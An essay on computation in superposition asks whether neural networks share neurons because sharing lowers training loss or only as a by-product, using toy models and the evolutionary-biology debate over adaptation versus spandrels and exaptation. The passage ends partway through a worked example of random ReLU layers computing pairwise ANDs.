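# Computation in superposition as an adaptive explanation of why networks share neurons

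## Shared neurons, storage and computation

Polysemantic neurons are units of an artificial neural network that respond to several unrelated properties of the input. For instance, a single neuron in a language model might respond to both French text and references to basketball. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note that some neurons in image-recognition networks match one recognisable property, such as a curve, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Polysemantic neurons make networks hard to interpret, and researchers disagree about why they arise. Sharing neurons may help a network keep track of more properties, or compute more with them, than it could with one neuron per property. It may instead be a side effect of how training starts and proceeds.

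### Neurons, features and directions

Each neuron in a network layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The usual choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are.

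The activations of m neurons form a point in m-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French". Elhage and colleagues work from the hypothesis that each feature has its own direction in that space, which they concede is not a trivial claim. If the features have values x₁, x₂ and so on, and directions w₁, w₂ and so on, the activation vector is the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …. Elhage and colleagues do not settle on a definition of "feature", but they lean towards defining it as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

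A readout is a weighted sum of activations that recovers the value of one feature. If all feature directions are at right angles, a readout along w₁ returns x₁ exactly, but an m-dimensional space can hold only m such directions. Any further feature must overlap with others, so a readout also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active. This added error is called interference. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, using overlapping directions.

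*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through the smallest example, two features in one dimension. Let x₁ and x₂ each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently. The network keeps only the number h = x₁ − x₂, then estimates x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h). If only x₁ is active, h is 1 and both estimates are correct. If only x₂ is active, h is −1 and both are still correct, because the ReLU sets the estimate of x₁ to 0 instead of −1. If neither is active, h is 0 and both estimates are correctly 0. The scheme fails only when both features are active, because they cancel to give h = 0 and both estimates come out as 0.

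That failure has probability p², so the expected squared error over the two features is 2p². A network that dedicates the dimension to x₁ and always answers 0 for x₂ has an error of p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and much better for sparse features (only a few of which are active on any one input). At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without. A fairer comparison is with a network that answers the average value p for x₂, which has an error of p(1 − p). Sharing is better than this network when p is below one third. The ReLU is essential here. Shi and colleagues calculate that without it, the best linear readout accounts for only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are.

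The number of directions that can be almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues rely heavily on this fact. Whether features can be recovered still depends on which inputs occur. Three features that take no negative values can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, and ReLU estimates then recover any one of them perfectly when it is active alone. When all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

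### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Overlapping feature directions produce polysemantic neurons, but so can rotating directions that don't overlap. Suppose there are two features and two neurons, ignoring the ReLU, and each feature has its own neuron. If this arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, one neuron carries (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and the other (x₁ + x₂)/√2, so both respond to both features and are polysemantic. The two directions are still at right angles, so adding the activations and dividing by √2 returns x₁ exactly, with no interference from x₂. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) shows this rotated arrangement beside an overlapping one, and in both drawings each neuron receives input from each feature.

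The effect of such a rotation depends on the layer. Without a nonlinear function, one can rotate the activations, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and have the same network as before. A ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues therefore argue that a ReLU layer somewhat favors features that line up with neurons, but does not guarantee that they will. Shi and colleagues describe another source of mixing, in which random starting weights put several features on one neuron even though there is room for each to have its own. A list of the things a neuron responds to therefore cannot establish superposition. Establishing it requires the feature directions and some evidence that the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

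### The storage argument

People had speculated about superposition earlier, but the argument took its present form in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues built a small network whose only task is to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct it. The input x contains n features, each of which is 0 with a probability set by the experimenters and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes h = Wx, where h has m < n entries, and returns ReLU(Wᵀh + b) as its reconstruction, so the same directions store and read the features. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, weighted by an importance that the experimenters assign to each feature.

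When a network is trained to represent five features in two dimensions, the result depends on how sparse the features are. If the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and does not represent the other three. When each feature is absent from 80 percent of inputs, the network represents four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, as in the example above. At 90 percent, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

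Elhage and colleagues explain the pattern by two competing terms in the loss. For a version of the network without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum, the interference, rises as their directions overlap, and in a purely linear network it always rises enough to make an extra feature not worth having. The ReLU changes the balance. On an input with one active feature, a negative overlap costs nothing, since the ReLU sets the unwanted value to 0, and a negative bias can remove small positive overlaps as well. The sparser the features, the more such inputs dominate the average. Sharing a dimension then lowers the loss, and this is the core of the case that sharing has a benefit.

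*Toy Models of Superposition* hypothesises that the networks people train in practice may be "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". In the imagined larger network, every feature has its own neuron and features don't interfere with each other. The real network approximates this with fewer neurons, at the expense of some error. The paper says it is very unclear what generalises from its toy models to real networks.

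One variant of the experiment bears directly on neurons because it puts a ReLU on the compressed layer. With ten features and five neurons, every neuron was dedicated to a single feature when features were active at least half of the time, and every neuron was polysemantic when features were active on 8 percent of inputs or fewer. Elhage and colleagues trained a thousand networks for each setting and showed only the one with the lowest loss, though they say that typical networks were often similar. They also name a serious weakness of the experiment. The task is only to reproduce the input, so the neurons share storage but compute nothing new, and the ReLU on the compressed layer merely restricts how the network can encode its features. If that layer is given a bias, training shifts the neurons into the range where a ReLU is linear.

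Scherlis and colleagues asked more exactly when sharing a dimension minimises loss. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

which one can read as the fraction of a dimension that the feature occupies. It is 1 for a feature whose direction is at right angles to all others and one half for each member of an opposite pair. The capacities can never add up to more than the number of dimensions, so capacity behaves like a budget. Suppose that a little more capacity for one feature would reduce the loss by more than the same amount for another. Then moving some across improves the network, and it goes on improving until the two gains are equal or one feature has a whole dimension or none. At the optimum, features share only if an extra unit of capacity would buy the same reduction in loss for each of them. There must also be diminishing returns. If each further slice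 of a dimension were worth more than the last, the best policy would be to give whole dimensions to the most important features and nothing to the rest.

They solved the problem completely for one network. Its neurons square their inputs, and its target is a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, of independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. Whether features share dimensions depends on their importance v and their kurtosis k, the average fourth power of a feature, which is high when the feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and features at or below that value never share. Above it, features share when v lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ is a threshold that depends on how many dimensions are available. More important features get a dimension to themselves, and less important ones are not represented. Sparsity widens this range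 by raising the kurtosis. A feature that is 0 except with probability p, when it is equally likely to be plus or minus some fixed size, has a kurtosis of 1/p. If it is active on 2 percent of inputs, k is 50 and the range runs from about 4 percent of λ up to λ.

Scherlis and colleagues present their model as one of computation rather than compression, and its neurons do compute squares that a larger network would spread over more neurons. But the network combines all the squares into a single output number, so it never has to output them separately. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups the model with earlier work in which some of the computation does not happen in superposition, and describes the models of Elhage and colleagues as involving almost no computation.

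### Why computing asks for more

Suppose a layer stores two features that are easy to read, x₁ ("the text is in French") and x₂ ("the text is about law"). A later step may depend on their conjunction, a new feature that equals 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and equals 0 otherwise. A readout has the form ax₁ + bx₂ + c, which cannot compute this feature. It must give 0 when both features are absent, so c is 0. It must also give 0 when only x₁ or only x₂ is present, so a and b are 0 too. The readout then gives 0 when both features are present, where the correct value is 1. Computing the conjunction from the stored features therefore requires a nonlinear operation.

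One neuron is enough. Give it a weight of 1 on each feature and a bias of −1, so that it computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The sum is −1 when neither feature is active, 0 when one is, and 1 when both are, so the neuron outputs 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise. This is an exact AND gate on a dedicated neuron, and Hänni and colleagues treat it as the naive solution against which to compare cleverer ones. They define the universal AND task as computing the AND of every pair in a set of sparse yes-or-no features. The naive solution needs a neuron for each pair, and m features make m(m − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for a hundred features and 499,500 for a thousand. A layer of 200 neurons could give each of a hundred features its own neuron but would be far too small to do the same for each AND. If sharing neurons is useful in such a layer, it is because the layer has too few neurons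 to compute each AND separately, not because it lacks room for the inputs.

A code that stores features well can still make some functions of them impossible to compute. With h = x₁ − x₂, both features can be recovered almost perfectly when p is small, but their AND cannot be computed from h. The AND equals 1 only when both features are active, and then h is 0, just as it is when both are absent. A loss that rewards only the recovery of individual features barely penalizes this failure, because the two features rarely occur together. An average error on the AND would barely penalize it either, since a network that always outputs 0 is wrong only with probability p².

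Hänni and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard. A layer represents a function if some readout comes within a small error ε of the function's value on every permitted input. The weaker and more common standard requires only that a flat boundary separate the inputs on which the function is 1 from those on which it is 0. They prove that two features can meet this weaker standard even when no additional ReLU layer, whatever its weights, can make their AND separable, so it is a poor basis for further computation.

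### What counts as computation in superposition

Elhage and colleagues used the phrase "computation in superposition" for a small trained network that outputs the absolute values of its inputs. Later authors define its scope differently. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, use it for implementing more nonlinear functions than a network has nonlinearities when the inputs are sparse, regardless of how the network receives those inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, use the phrase just as broadly, for a network with 100 input features, 50 ReLU neurons and 100 outputs, where each input and output has its own line. Hänni and colleagues treat two cases, one with a separate line for each input feature and a harder one in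 which the inputs are themselves in superposition. In both, the computed ANDs stay in the neurons' activations as overlapping directions.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use the strictest definition of computation in superposition. They require inputs, neurons and outputs all to be in superposition, because a layer in the middle of a real network receives its features already mixed and must pass them on mixed. They object that earlier work by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni put only the neurons in superposition and so avoided some of the main difficulties. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that the construction for that easier setting outperforms the lower bound they prove for their own, so a result about one version of the problem does not carry over to the other.

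"Compressed computation" is a more modest set-up, with few neurons but with inputs and outputs that are not in superposition. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* for a network that performs more computations than it has neurons. They trained a layer of 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The features entered and left that layer through a space of 1,000 dimensions, far more than they needed. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, also uses unmixed inputs and outputs for the universal AND task, and calls this a deliberate simplification.

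A network of this design does not necessarily compute in superposition in the broad sense. Its 50 neurons could compute 50 of the functions perfectly and none of the other 50, so it would have 100 outputs but no shared computation. Computation in superposition also relies on sparsity to keep interference tolerable. Braun and colleagues suspected that their network depended on sparsity less than one would expect, so they wondered whether compressed computation and computation in superposition might be "subtly distinct phenomena". Bhagat and colleagues later argued that this network probably does not compute in superposition at all. A network that did compute all 100 functions of sparse features with 50 neurons would meet their definition but not Adler and Shavit's.

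### The adaptive and the incidental account

On the adaptive account, networks share neurons because sharing lowered the training loss. Sharing may have done this by letting a network store more features than it has dimensions, compute more functions than it has neurons, or both.

On the incidental account, sharing is a by-product of random starting weights, noise, or regularisation (penalties that keep weights or activity small), not something training favoured because it helped the network. A neuron may then serve two unrelated features even when the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

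## When a benefit is evidence of adaptation

Both accounts are consistent with sharing neurons lowering the loss, but they differ on whether the lower loss is why networks share them. Evolutionary biologists have long debated the same inference, from what a trait does for an organism to why the organism has it. Most of the standards for claims about networks come from that debate.

### Usefulness and origin

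Sutures, the seams between the unfused bones of a young mammal's skull, make birth easier, but Darwin did not conclude that they are an adaptation for it. In an 1859 passage that Gould and Vrba (1982) quote in *Exaptation*, he pointed out that young birds and reptiles also have sutures, although they only have to get out of a broken egg. He inferred that sutures arose from "the laws of growth" and that mammals later took advantage of them. On this view, birth does not explain why sutures exist, even if they are indispensable for it.

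George Williams made this caution a rule in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). Gould and Vrba report that he wanted biologists to speak of adaptation only when they could "attribute the origin and perfection of this design to a long period of selection" for the role in question. A trait's function is what it does in that role, and any other useful result is an effect. Whoever claims an adaptation must therefore provide evidence of that selection, because usefulness alone does not establish it.

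Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, accused their colleagues of ignoring the burden. They opened with an example from architecture. When a dome rests on four round arches, the spaces between the arches form tapering triangular surfaces, which Gould and Lewontin called spandrels. In the Basilica of Saint Mark in Venice, mosaics fill these surfaces so well that a visitor might think the architect made the triangles for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin argued that the triangles resulted from putting a dome on arches, and that the artists then decorated them.

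Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists made the visitor's mistake all the time. In what they called the "adaptationist programme", biologists split an organism into separate traits and propose an adaptive story for each, with trade-offs between competing demands as the only limit on perfection. Gould and Lewontin objected that these biologists accept stories because they are plausible, confuse a trait's present usefulness with the reason for its origin, and neglect alternatives such as chance and the side effects of growth. They did not deny natural selection. Gould later said in *The Pattern of Life's History* that selection "obviously happens" and that the target was the idea that it is responsible for everything in the form of organisms.

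Three years after the spandrels paper, Gould and Vrba proposed the term "exaptation" for a useful trait that selection did not build for its present use. Such a trait may have begun as an adaptation for something else, or it may have had no use at all. One of their examples resembles the question about networks because it also concerns storage and a later use. On a hypothesis they take from the biologist L. B. Halstead, the earliest vertebrates laid down calcium phosphate in their skin as a metabolic reserve, and bone came to support the body only much later. The mechanism that makes bone would then be an adaptation for storage and an exaptation for support. Gould and Vrba call the later changes to bone, its larger deposits and its arrangement into an internal skeleton, secondary adaptations for support.

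A second case shows what kind of evidence can separate the hypotheses. Female spotted hyenas have external genitals that look almost exactly like a male's, and hyenas sniff each other's genitals when they meet. Hans Kruuk inferred in 1972 that the female organs evolved for this ceremony. Gould and Vrba suggested instead that they are a by-product of high levels of androgens (male sex hormones), which may also make the females large and dominant. They cite a 1979 study that found no difference in blood androgens between male and female spotted hyenas. In the two other species of the hyena family that it covered, females had much lower levels than males and had no such organs. This comparison gives evidence about the trait's origin that watching more ceremonies could not. It doesn't settle the matter, because selection might have favoured the organs and raised androgen levels to produce them,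 with size and dominance as the by-product, as Gould and Vrba concede.

### What adaptationists replied

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Daniel Dennett challenged the architectural example. The surfaces in Venice are properly called pendentives, a correction that *The Spandrels of San Marco or Rather the Pendentives* also makes, and Dennett argued that a dome can rest on arches in other ways. If the builders preferred pendentives because they make good surfaces for pictures, then the pictures help to explain why the pendentives are there. His objection also applies to networks. Calling neuron sharing a by-product is a causal claim that needs evidence, just as calling it an adaptation does. Anyone who makes that claim has to say which other arrangements of neurons training could have produced, and at what loss.

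Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, argue that stories without adaptation are just as easy to invent. If adaptationism were untestable because another adaptive story is easy to invent, then the view that several forces shape evolution would be untestable too. David Queller replied more harshly in 1995, calling the spandrels paper an "attempted intellectual lynching" of sociobiology, the evolutionary study of social behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that reading historically incorrect at best, because the paper was part of a much longer debate.

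*Why Exaptation Is an Unnecessary Term in the Science of Form* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, argues that a change of function needs no new word because adaptive evolution always modifies older structures, as when selection adapted penguins' wings for swimming. This objection is fair when selection reshaped the trait after its use changed, but weaker when a trait acquires a use without changing. That could easily happen in a network whose later layers learn to use a pattern that earlier layers already contain.

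Part of the quarrel over adaptationism arises because people use the word for different positions. *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2001) separates an empirical claim about how much selection explains, a claim that apparent design is the most important thing for biology to explain, and the methodological advice to look for adaptations. Only the empirical claim has a direct counterpart in the dispute over shared neurons. Someone can find it productive to ask what a polysemantic neuron is for and still accept that many have no function.

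### How good a fit has to be

An optimality model calculates which trait would do best under given constraints, and biologists compare that trait with the one organisms have. The capacity analysis of Scherlis and colleagues is an optimality model of networks. Orzack and Sober distinguish three conclusions a researcher might draw from such a comparison. The weakest is that selection played some role in the trait's evolution. A stronger one is that selection was an important cause. The strongest is that selection alone is enough to explain the trait, and that the trait is the best of the available alternatives.

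Selection can be present without being important. If one version of a gene has a small advantage s in a population of effective size N, and 2Ns is much less than 1, chance outweighs the advantage, and anyone predicting the trait can ignore selection without losing accuracy. Even when selection is important, it may not be sufficient to produce the best trait. If the fittest individuals carry two different versions of a gene, some of their offspring won't, so selection cannot give the whole population the best trait.

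For the strongest conclusion, Orzack and Sober require the model's numbers to match the data, not just its trend. They show that commentators had judged such matches loosely, variously finding "incredible precision" and "a great deal of scatter" in the same sex-ratio data. They also require the match to hold for individuals. A population in which 40 percent of animals always do A and the rest never do has the same average as one in which every animal does A 40 percent of the time, but each individual follows the optimal mixed strategy only in the second. They knew of only two sets of studies that made this distinction. One examined female digger wasps, which each chose about twelve times in their lives whether to dig a nest or enter another wasp's. In a New Hampshire population, the observed mix did not differ significantly from the predicted one, and individual wasps did not differ significantly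 from each other.

Even an exact match between a model and the data does not favor that model over a rival that matches equally well. Orzack and Sober give the example of two models, one with selection and one without, that predict the same distribution of data.

Brandon and Rausher (2017), in *Testing Adaptationism*, call both the hypothesis and the test "seriously flawed". Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, objects that biologists seldom use optimality models to claim that selection was the only important influence. More often they claim only that the model represents selection's contribution correctly. This weaker claim is the relevant one here. On the adaptive account, the benefit must be an important cause of sharing, but trained networks need not share neurons in the best possible way, and random starting weights may still determine which features share a neuron.

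### "Selected for" without a population

Natural selection works on a population whose members differ and reproduce. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the weights of a single network a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It involves no competition or reproduction, so whether training can select for anything depends on what selection requires.

The philosopher Larry Wright defined function in 1973 without mentioning populations. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but it is there because it pumps. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with re-orienting the debate, and much of what followed refined its idea. Philosophers call such accounts etiological because they define function by causal history. Millikan,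 in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, builds her account on reproduction. She says that both reproduction and the causal-historical "because" need careful definition. A single network under training leaves no copies in any ordinary sense, so it fits Wright's definition better than hers.

Applied to training, the formula says that a trait was selected for a benefit if the trait's effect on the loss helps to explain why the weights moved to it or stayed there. The example of two features in one dimension can make this exact. Each feature is active with probability p. Fix the weight of x₁ at 1 and let training set the weight w of x₂, so that h = x₁ + wx₂, with ReLU(h) and ReLU(wh) as the estimates of the two features. At w = 0 the dimension serves x₁ alone. At w = −1 the two features share it. Between these values the expected squared error is

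L(w) = p(1 − p)(1 − w²)² + p²(1 + w²).

The left-hand term comes from inputs on which only x₂ is active, and the right-hand term from inputs on which both features are. With a step size of η, one step of gradient descent changes w by

Δw = ηw[4p(1 − p)(1 − w²) − 2p²].

At p = 0.01 the bracket is positive when w is close to zero, so a small negative weight becomes more negative until it settles just short of −1. The error falls from 0.01 to 0.0002. The positive part of the bracket exists only because sharing lets the network recover x₂, and the negative part comes from interference. If we remove errors on x₂ from the loss, the change per step becomes −2ηp²w, and sharing slowly disappears. The network therefore shares its dimension because sharing preserves x₂, as Wright's formula requires.

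In real networks, which have millions of weights that each affect many things at once, a trait can grow as the loss falls without helping to lower it. Suppose training adjusts a neuron's weights to detect French text, and the same adjustment makes the neuron respond to an unrelated feature that no later layer uses. The extra response appears as the loss falls, just as the hyena's organs may have appeared along with high androgen levels. To show that sharing is an adaptation, we therefore need to know what would have happened if sharing had brought no benefit, as well as that sharing and loss changed together.

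A different kind of selection occurs when researchers train many networks and keep the best, as Elhage and colleagues did in their ReLU experiment. The researchers select from a population, but only after training has ended. If sharing is common only among the best networks, then it is beneficial, but gradient descent does not reliably produce it.

### Evolutionary explanation applied to trained networks

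Saphra (2023) argues in *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in The Gradient, that researchers who examine only a finished network are liable to tell just-so stories about it. Saphra writes that a pattern could appear in a trained network without being important to it. For example, it may be a vestige, like the human tailbone, that mattered early in training but no longer does, or a side effect, like DNA that has no influence on the body. There is some reason to expect vestiges in language models, because they behave like simple statistics of short word sequences early in training and only later show linguistic patterns. Saphra recommends repeating any analysis on several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

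In an example from Saphra's own research, text classifiers trained from different random seeds fell into distinct clusters that generalised differently. The team suspected that training had trapped the classifiers in separate basins of the loss, but one cluster might just have contained slower learners that would eventually join the other. The checkpoints showed that some classifiers did move to the better cluster, while those at the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on.

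Saphra concedes that gradient descent "is not literally biological evolution" and limits the essay's recommendation in two ways. Some claims need no history, such as the claim that a neuron activates in the presence of a certain property, and causal claims need interventions, which observing training cannot replace. Saphra can still disagree with anyone who thinks a trait's performance can settle its origin, but has less to dispute in a method like Orzack and Sober's. They describe their test as complementary to the study of a trait's ancestry, and accept that a trait that is optimal now may have evolved in a different environment.

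Gould and Vrba admit that reconstructing a trait's evolutionary history is difficult and often impossible. A network's history is easier to study, because researchers can easily save it during training and can also rerun the training from the same starting weights with a different loss.

### Four tests

Four tests follow from this reading of "selected for": whether the benefit is large enough under realistic conditions, whether training can reach the arrangement that provides it, whether sharing depends on it, and whether later layers use what the shared neurons compute.

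The size of a benefit matters because other influences on the weights compete with it. If a common form of regularisation adds a penalty of λw² to the loss in the two-feature example, then at p = 0.01 sharing grows from a small negative weight only if λ is below 0.0197. With λ at 0.02, the weight shrinks to zero, even though sharing would still cut the error on the task from 0.01 to 0.0002. Noise from estimating the loss on small batches of data can have a similar effect, much as chance outweighs a small advantage in a small population. The benefit also has to be measured against the best network that uses dedicated neurons. A mathematical construction that saves neurons only at enormous widths shows that a benefit is possible, but that benefit can't have shaped a much narrower network.

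Training can miss an arrangement even when its benefit is large. If the two-feature network starts with a small positive weight instead of a negative one, at p = 0.01 and with no penalty, the features interfere even when only one of them is active. With small steps, training stops at a weight of about 0.17 and an error of about 0.00998, barely better than ignoring x₂. The arrangement with an error of 0.0002 has a negative weight, and gradient descent does not cross zero to reach it. Weights constructed by hand are therefore no evidence that training finds them. This test needs both the typical and the best results from networks trained from ordinary starting weights.

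Testing whether sharing depends on the benefit is the closest thing to a direct test of the causal claim. Experimenters change the benefit, keep everything else the same as far as they can, and see whether sharing changes too. They can make features less sparse, widen the layer, or vary what the loss rewards. Changing the reward halfway through training tests whether the benefit maintains sharing that has already arisen. Orzack and Sober's point about individuals also applies here, so sharing needs to be measured in each network separately. If half of the networks share every neuron and the other half share none, the average suggests a moderate level of sharing that no network has.

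The final test is whether the network uses the benefit, and it matters most for computation. Recovering an AND by fitting a readout to a layer shows that the information is there, but it can also be there in a network with random weights. In an ordinary feedforward network, a layer's activations affect the error on the task only through later layers, so computing an AND that no later layer uses cannot have lowered the error. Researchers can test for use by removing the AND from the activations, leaving the individual features intact, and checking whether the output changes as it should if the network relied on the AND. Passing this test rules out a spandrel that nothing uses. An exaptation would also pass, so the timing matters too. Gould and Vrba make this point about repeated stretches of DNA, which some biologists explained by the flexibility that spare copies give to future evolution.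 A future use cannot cause a trait to exist. In the same way, an AND that later layers begin to read near the end of training cannot explain why neurons were already serving several features near the beginning.

### What each account predicts

The adaptive account covers two possible benefits, storage and computation. Exaptation is a mixed case in which sharing that arose from one cause later gained another use. The table compares the predictions of these explanations with those of the incidental account. "Sharing" means overlapping feature or function directions, not polysemantic neurons as such. "Sparsity falls" means each feature is active on more of the inputs.

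| Account | The layer becomes wide | Sparsity falls | The task changes from recall to computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage benefit | Sharing disappears once there is a dimension for each feature | Sharing falls, and the network drops less important features | Sharing still depends on how many features the layer must keep |
| Computing benefit | Sharing lasts until there is a neuron for each function that matters | Sharing falls, because interference spoils the computed functions | Sharing grows or changes its pattern to suit the rewarded functions |
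| Incidental | Some sharing remains and varies with the random start | Sharing does not track the shrinking benefit | No systematic change in response to the reward |
| Exaptation | The original cause of the sharing determines whether it remains | The later use can fail while the sharing remains | Later layers start to read what shared neurons already contain; any reshaping comes afterwards |

Varying the layer's width is the best way to tell the two benefits apart. In the earlier case of 200 neurons and 100 features, storage does not require features to share neurons, but the computing benefit predicts sharing if the loss rewards all 4,950 pairwise ANDs. With 5,000 neurons, each AND can also have its own neuron, so any sharing that remains needs another explanation.

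Changing sparsity is less informative. Both benefits shrink when features are active more often, so a fall in sharing supports the adaptive account as a whole but does not show which benefit was responsible. It also does not rule out the incidental account, because a feature's frequency affects how often and how strongly it moves the weights, which could alter the by-products of training. For the same reason, changing the task is more informative if the inputs and starting weights stay the same.

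Exaptation is the hardest of the four to exclude because it can produce the same finished network as adaptation for computing, differing only in the order of events. If neurons were already shared when computing the ANDs began to lower the loss, and the sharing hardly changed while later layers learned to read the ANDs, computation was a later use. If training rearranged the shared neurons so that the ANDs became easier to read, the rearrangement is a secondary adaptation for computing, whatever first caused the features to share neurons. A network that shared neurons for storage and later computed with them would still support the adaptive account, since storage lowered the loss.

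### When a second benefit adds support

How much a second benefit strengthens the case for adaptation depends on how much the first already explains. Suppose a layer has to keep 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, and the storage benefit is enough to make it share neurons. A computing benefit then adds little to the explanation. It might make the layer start sharing sooner or affect which features share a neuron, but the layer would have shared neurons without it.

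The two-feature network shows when an extra benefit would matter. With λ at 0.001, the storage benefit is many times larger than the penalty, so the network would share without any further benefit. With λ at 0.02, the storage benefit of recovering x₂ is 0.0197w² near w = 0, slightly less than the penalty of 0.02w². An additional computing benefit of 0.001w² would make the total exceed the penalty. The network would then share because of both benefits together, since neither would be enough alone.

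A computing benefit also extends the adaptive account to layers that storage cannot explain, in particular those with enough dimensions for their features but too few neurons for their functions. How much this adds depends on how common such layers are in real networks and whether later layers need many separate functions of the same features. An arrangement that is good for storage may be bad for computing, as the code h = x₁ − x₂ is. Where storage and computing favour different arrangements, the arrangement found in a trained network is evidence about which benefit shaped it.

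### A worked example of the odds

A review of *Adaptationism and Optimality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Baum and Donoghue's proposal for assessing how strongly an observation supports adaptation. They compare the likelihood that a trait would have evolved through selection for a specified role with the likelihood that it would have evolved without such selection. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the adaptive account after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods.

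Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that someone gives the adaptive and incidental accounts even odds, 1 to 1, for a certain layer. A researcher then recovers many ANDs from the layer with fitted readouts. If this result has a probability of 0.9 on either account, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1 and the odds remain 1 to 1. The result is no reason to prefer the adaptive account, even if it is striking, because it is just as probable on the incidental account.

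Next, the researcher retrains the network from the same starting weights with a loss that no longer rewards the ANDs, and sharing falls sharply. Suppose this drop had a probability of 0.8 if the adaptive account is true and 0.2 if the incidental one is. The likelihood ratio of 4 changes the odds from even to 4 to 1, which raises the probability of the adaptive account from 50 to 80 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to the discovery of a benefit. If storage could not be the benefit, the adaptive account would require a computing benefit, so the probability of finding one would be 1 on that account. If the probability were only 0.1 on the incidental account, the discovery would multiply the odds in favor of the adaptive account by 10. But mathematicians might well find that shared neurons can compute efficiently even if training never exploits this. If that raises the probability on the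 incidental account to 0.9, the factor is only about 1.1. If storage could also be the benefit, the adaptive account no longer requires a computing benefit. The probability of finding one might then be 0.95 on the adaptive account and 0.9 on the incidental one, which lowers the factor to about 1.06.

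## Theory: how a few neurons can compute many conjunctions

If training leads a network to share neurons because sharing helps it compute, then shared neurons must be able to compute. Hänni and colleagues showed that they can, at least for the universal AND task. They gave a recipe for setting the weights of one ReLU layer at random, and proved that if the layer is large enough, a readout can recover the AND of every pair of features.

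Any yes-or-no function of a few features is a weighted sum of the features and their ANDs. For example, "exactly one of x₁ and x₂" equals x₁ + x₂ − 2·AND(x₁, x₂). A layer that makes all the ANDs readable therefore makes every yes-or-no function of two features readable too.

### Random connections and averaged readouts

The layer has m yes-or-no inputs and d neurons. Each weight from an input to a neuron is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and every neuron has a bias of −1. If k of the inputs with weight 1 into a neuron are active, the neuron outputs ReLU(k − 1), which is 0 when k is 0 or 1 and k − 1 when k is larger. A positive output therefore means that at least two of these inputs are active, but it doesn't show which ones.

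The readout removes most of this ambiguity. It computes AND(x₁, x₂) by averaging the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both x₁ and x₂. If both features are active, every neuron in this group has at least two active inputs, so the average is at least 1. Otherwise, a neuron in the group fires only if enough of its other inputs are active. Because the connections are random, only some of the group will fire, and the average stays low as long as few features are active. The average is a weighted sum of activations, so it needs no further nonlinear operation.

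Each neuron belongs to the group for every pair of its inputs. The neurons are shared in a strong sense, since each AND is spread over many neurons and no neuron computes one on its own.

### An example with 100 features

With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs. In a layer of 1,000 neurons with p = 0.2, each neuron connects to about 20 features, and each feature connects to about 200 neurons. Each pair of features shares about 1,000 × 0.2² = 40 neurons.

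Suppose exactly two features are active. All 40 or so neurons in that pair's group output 1, so its readout is exactly 1. If a pair contains only one of the active features, a neuron in its group fires only if it also connects to the other active feature. This has a probability of 0.2, so the readout averages 0.2. If a pair contains neither active feature, a neuron in its group must connect to both of them to fire, so the readout averages 0.2² = 0.04. On any such input, one pair has both members active, 196 pairs have one and 4,753 have none. When fewer than two features are active, every neuron outputs 0 and all the readouts are correct.

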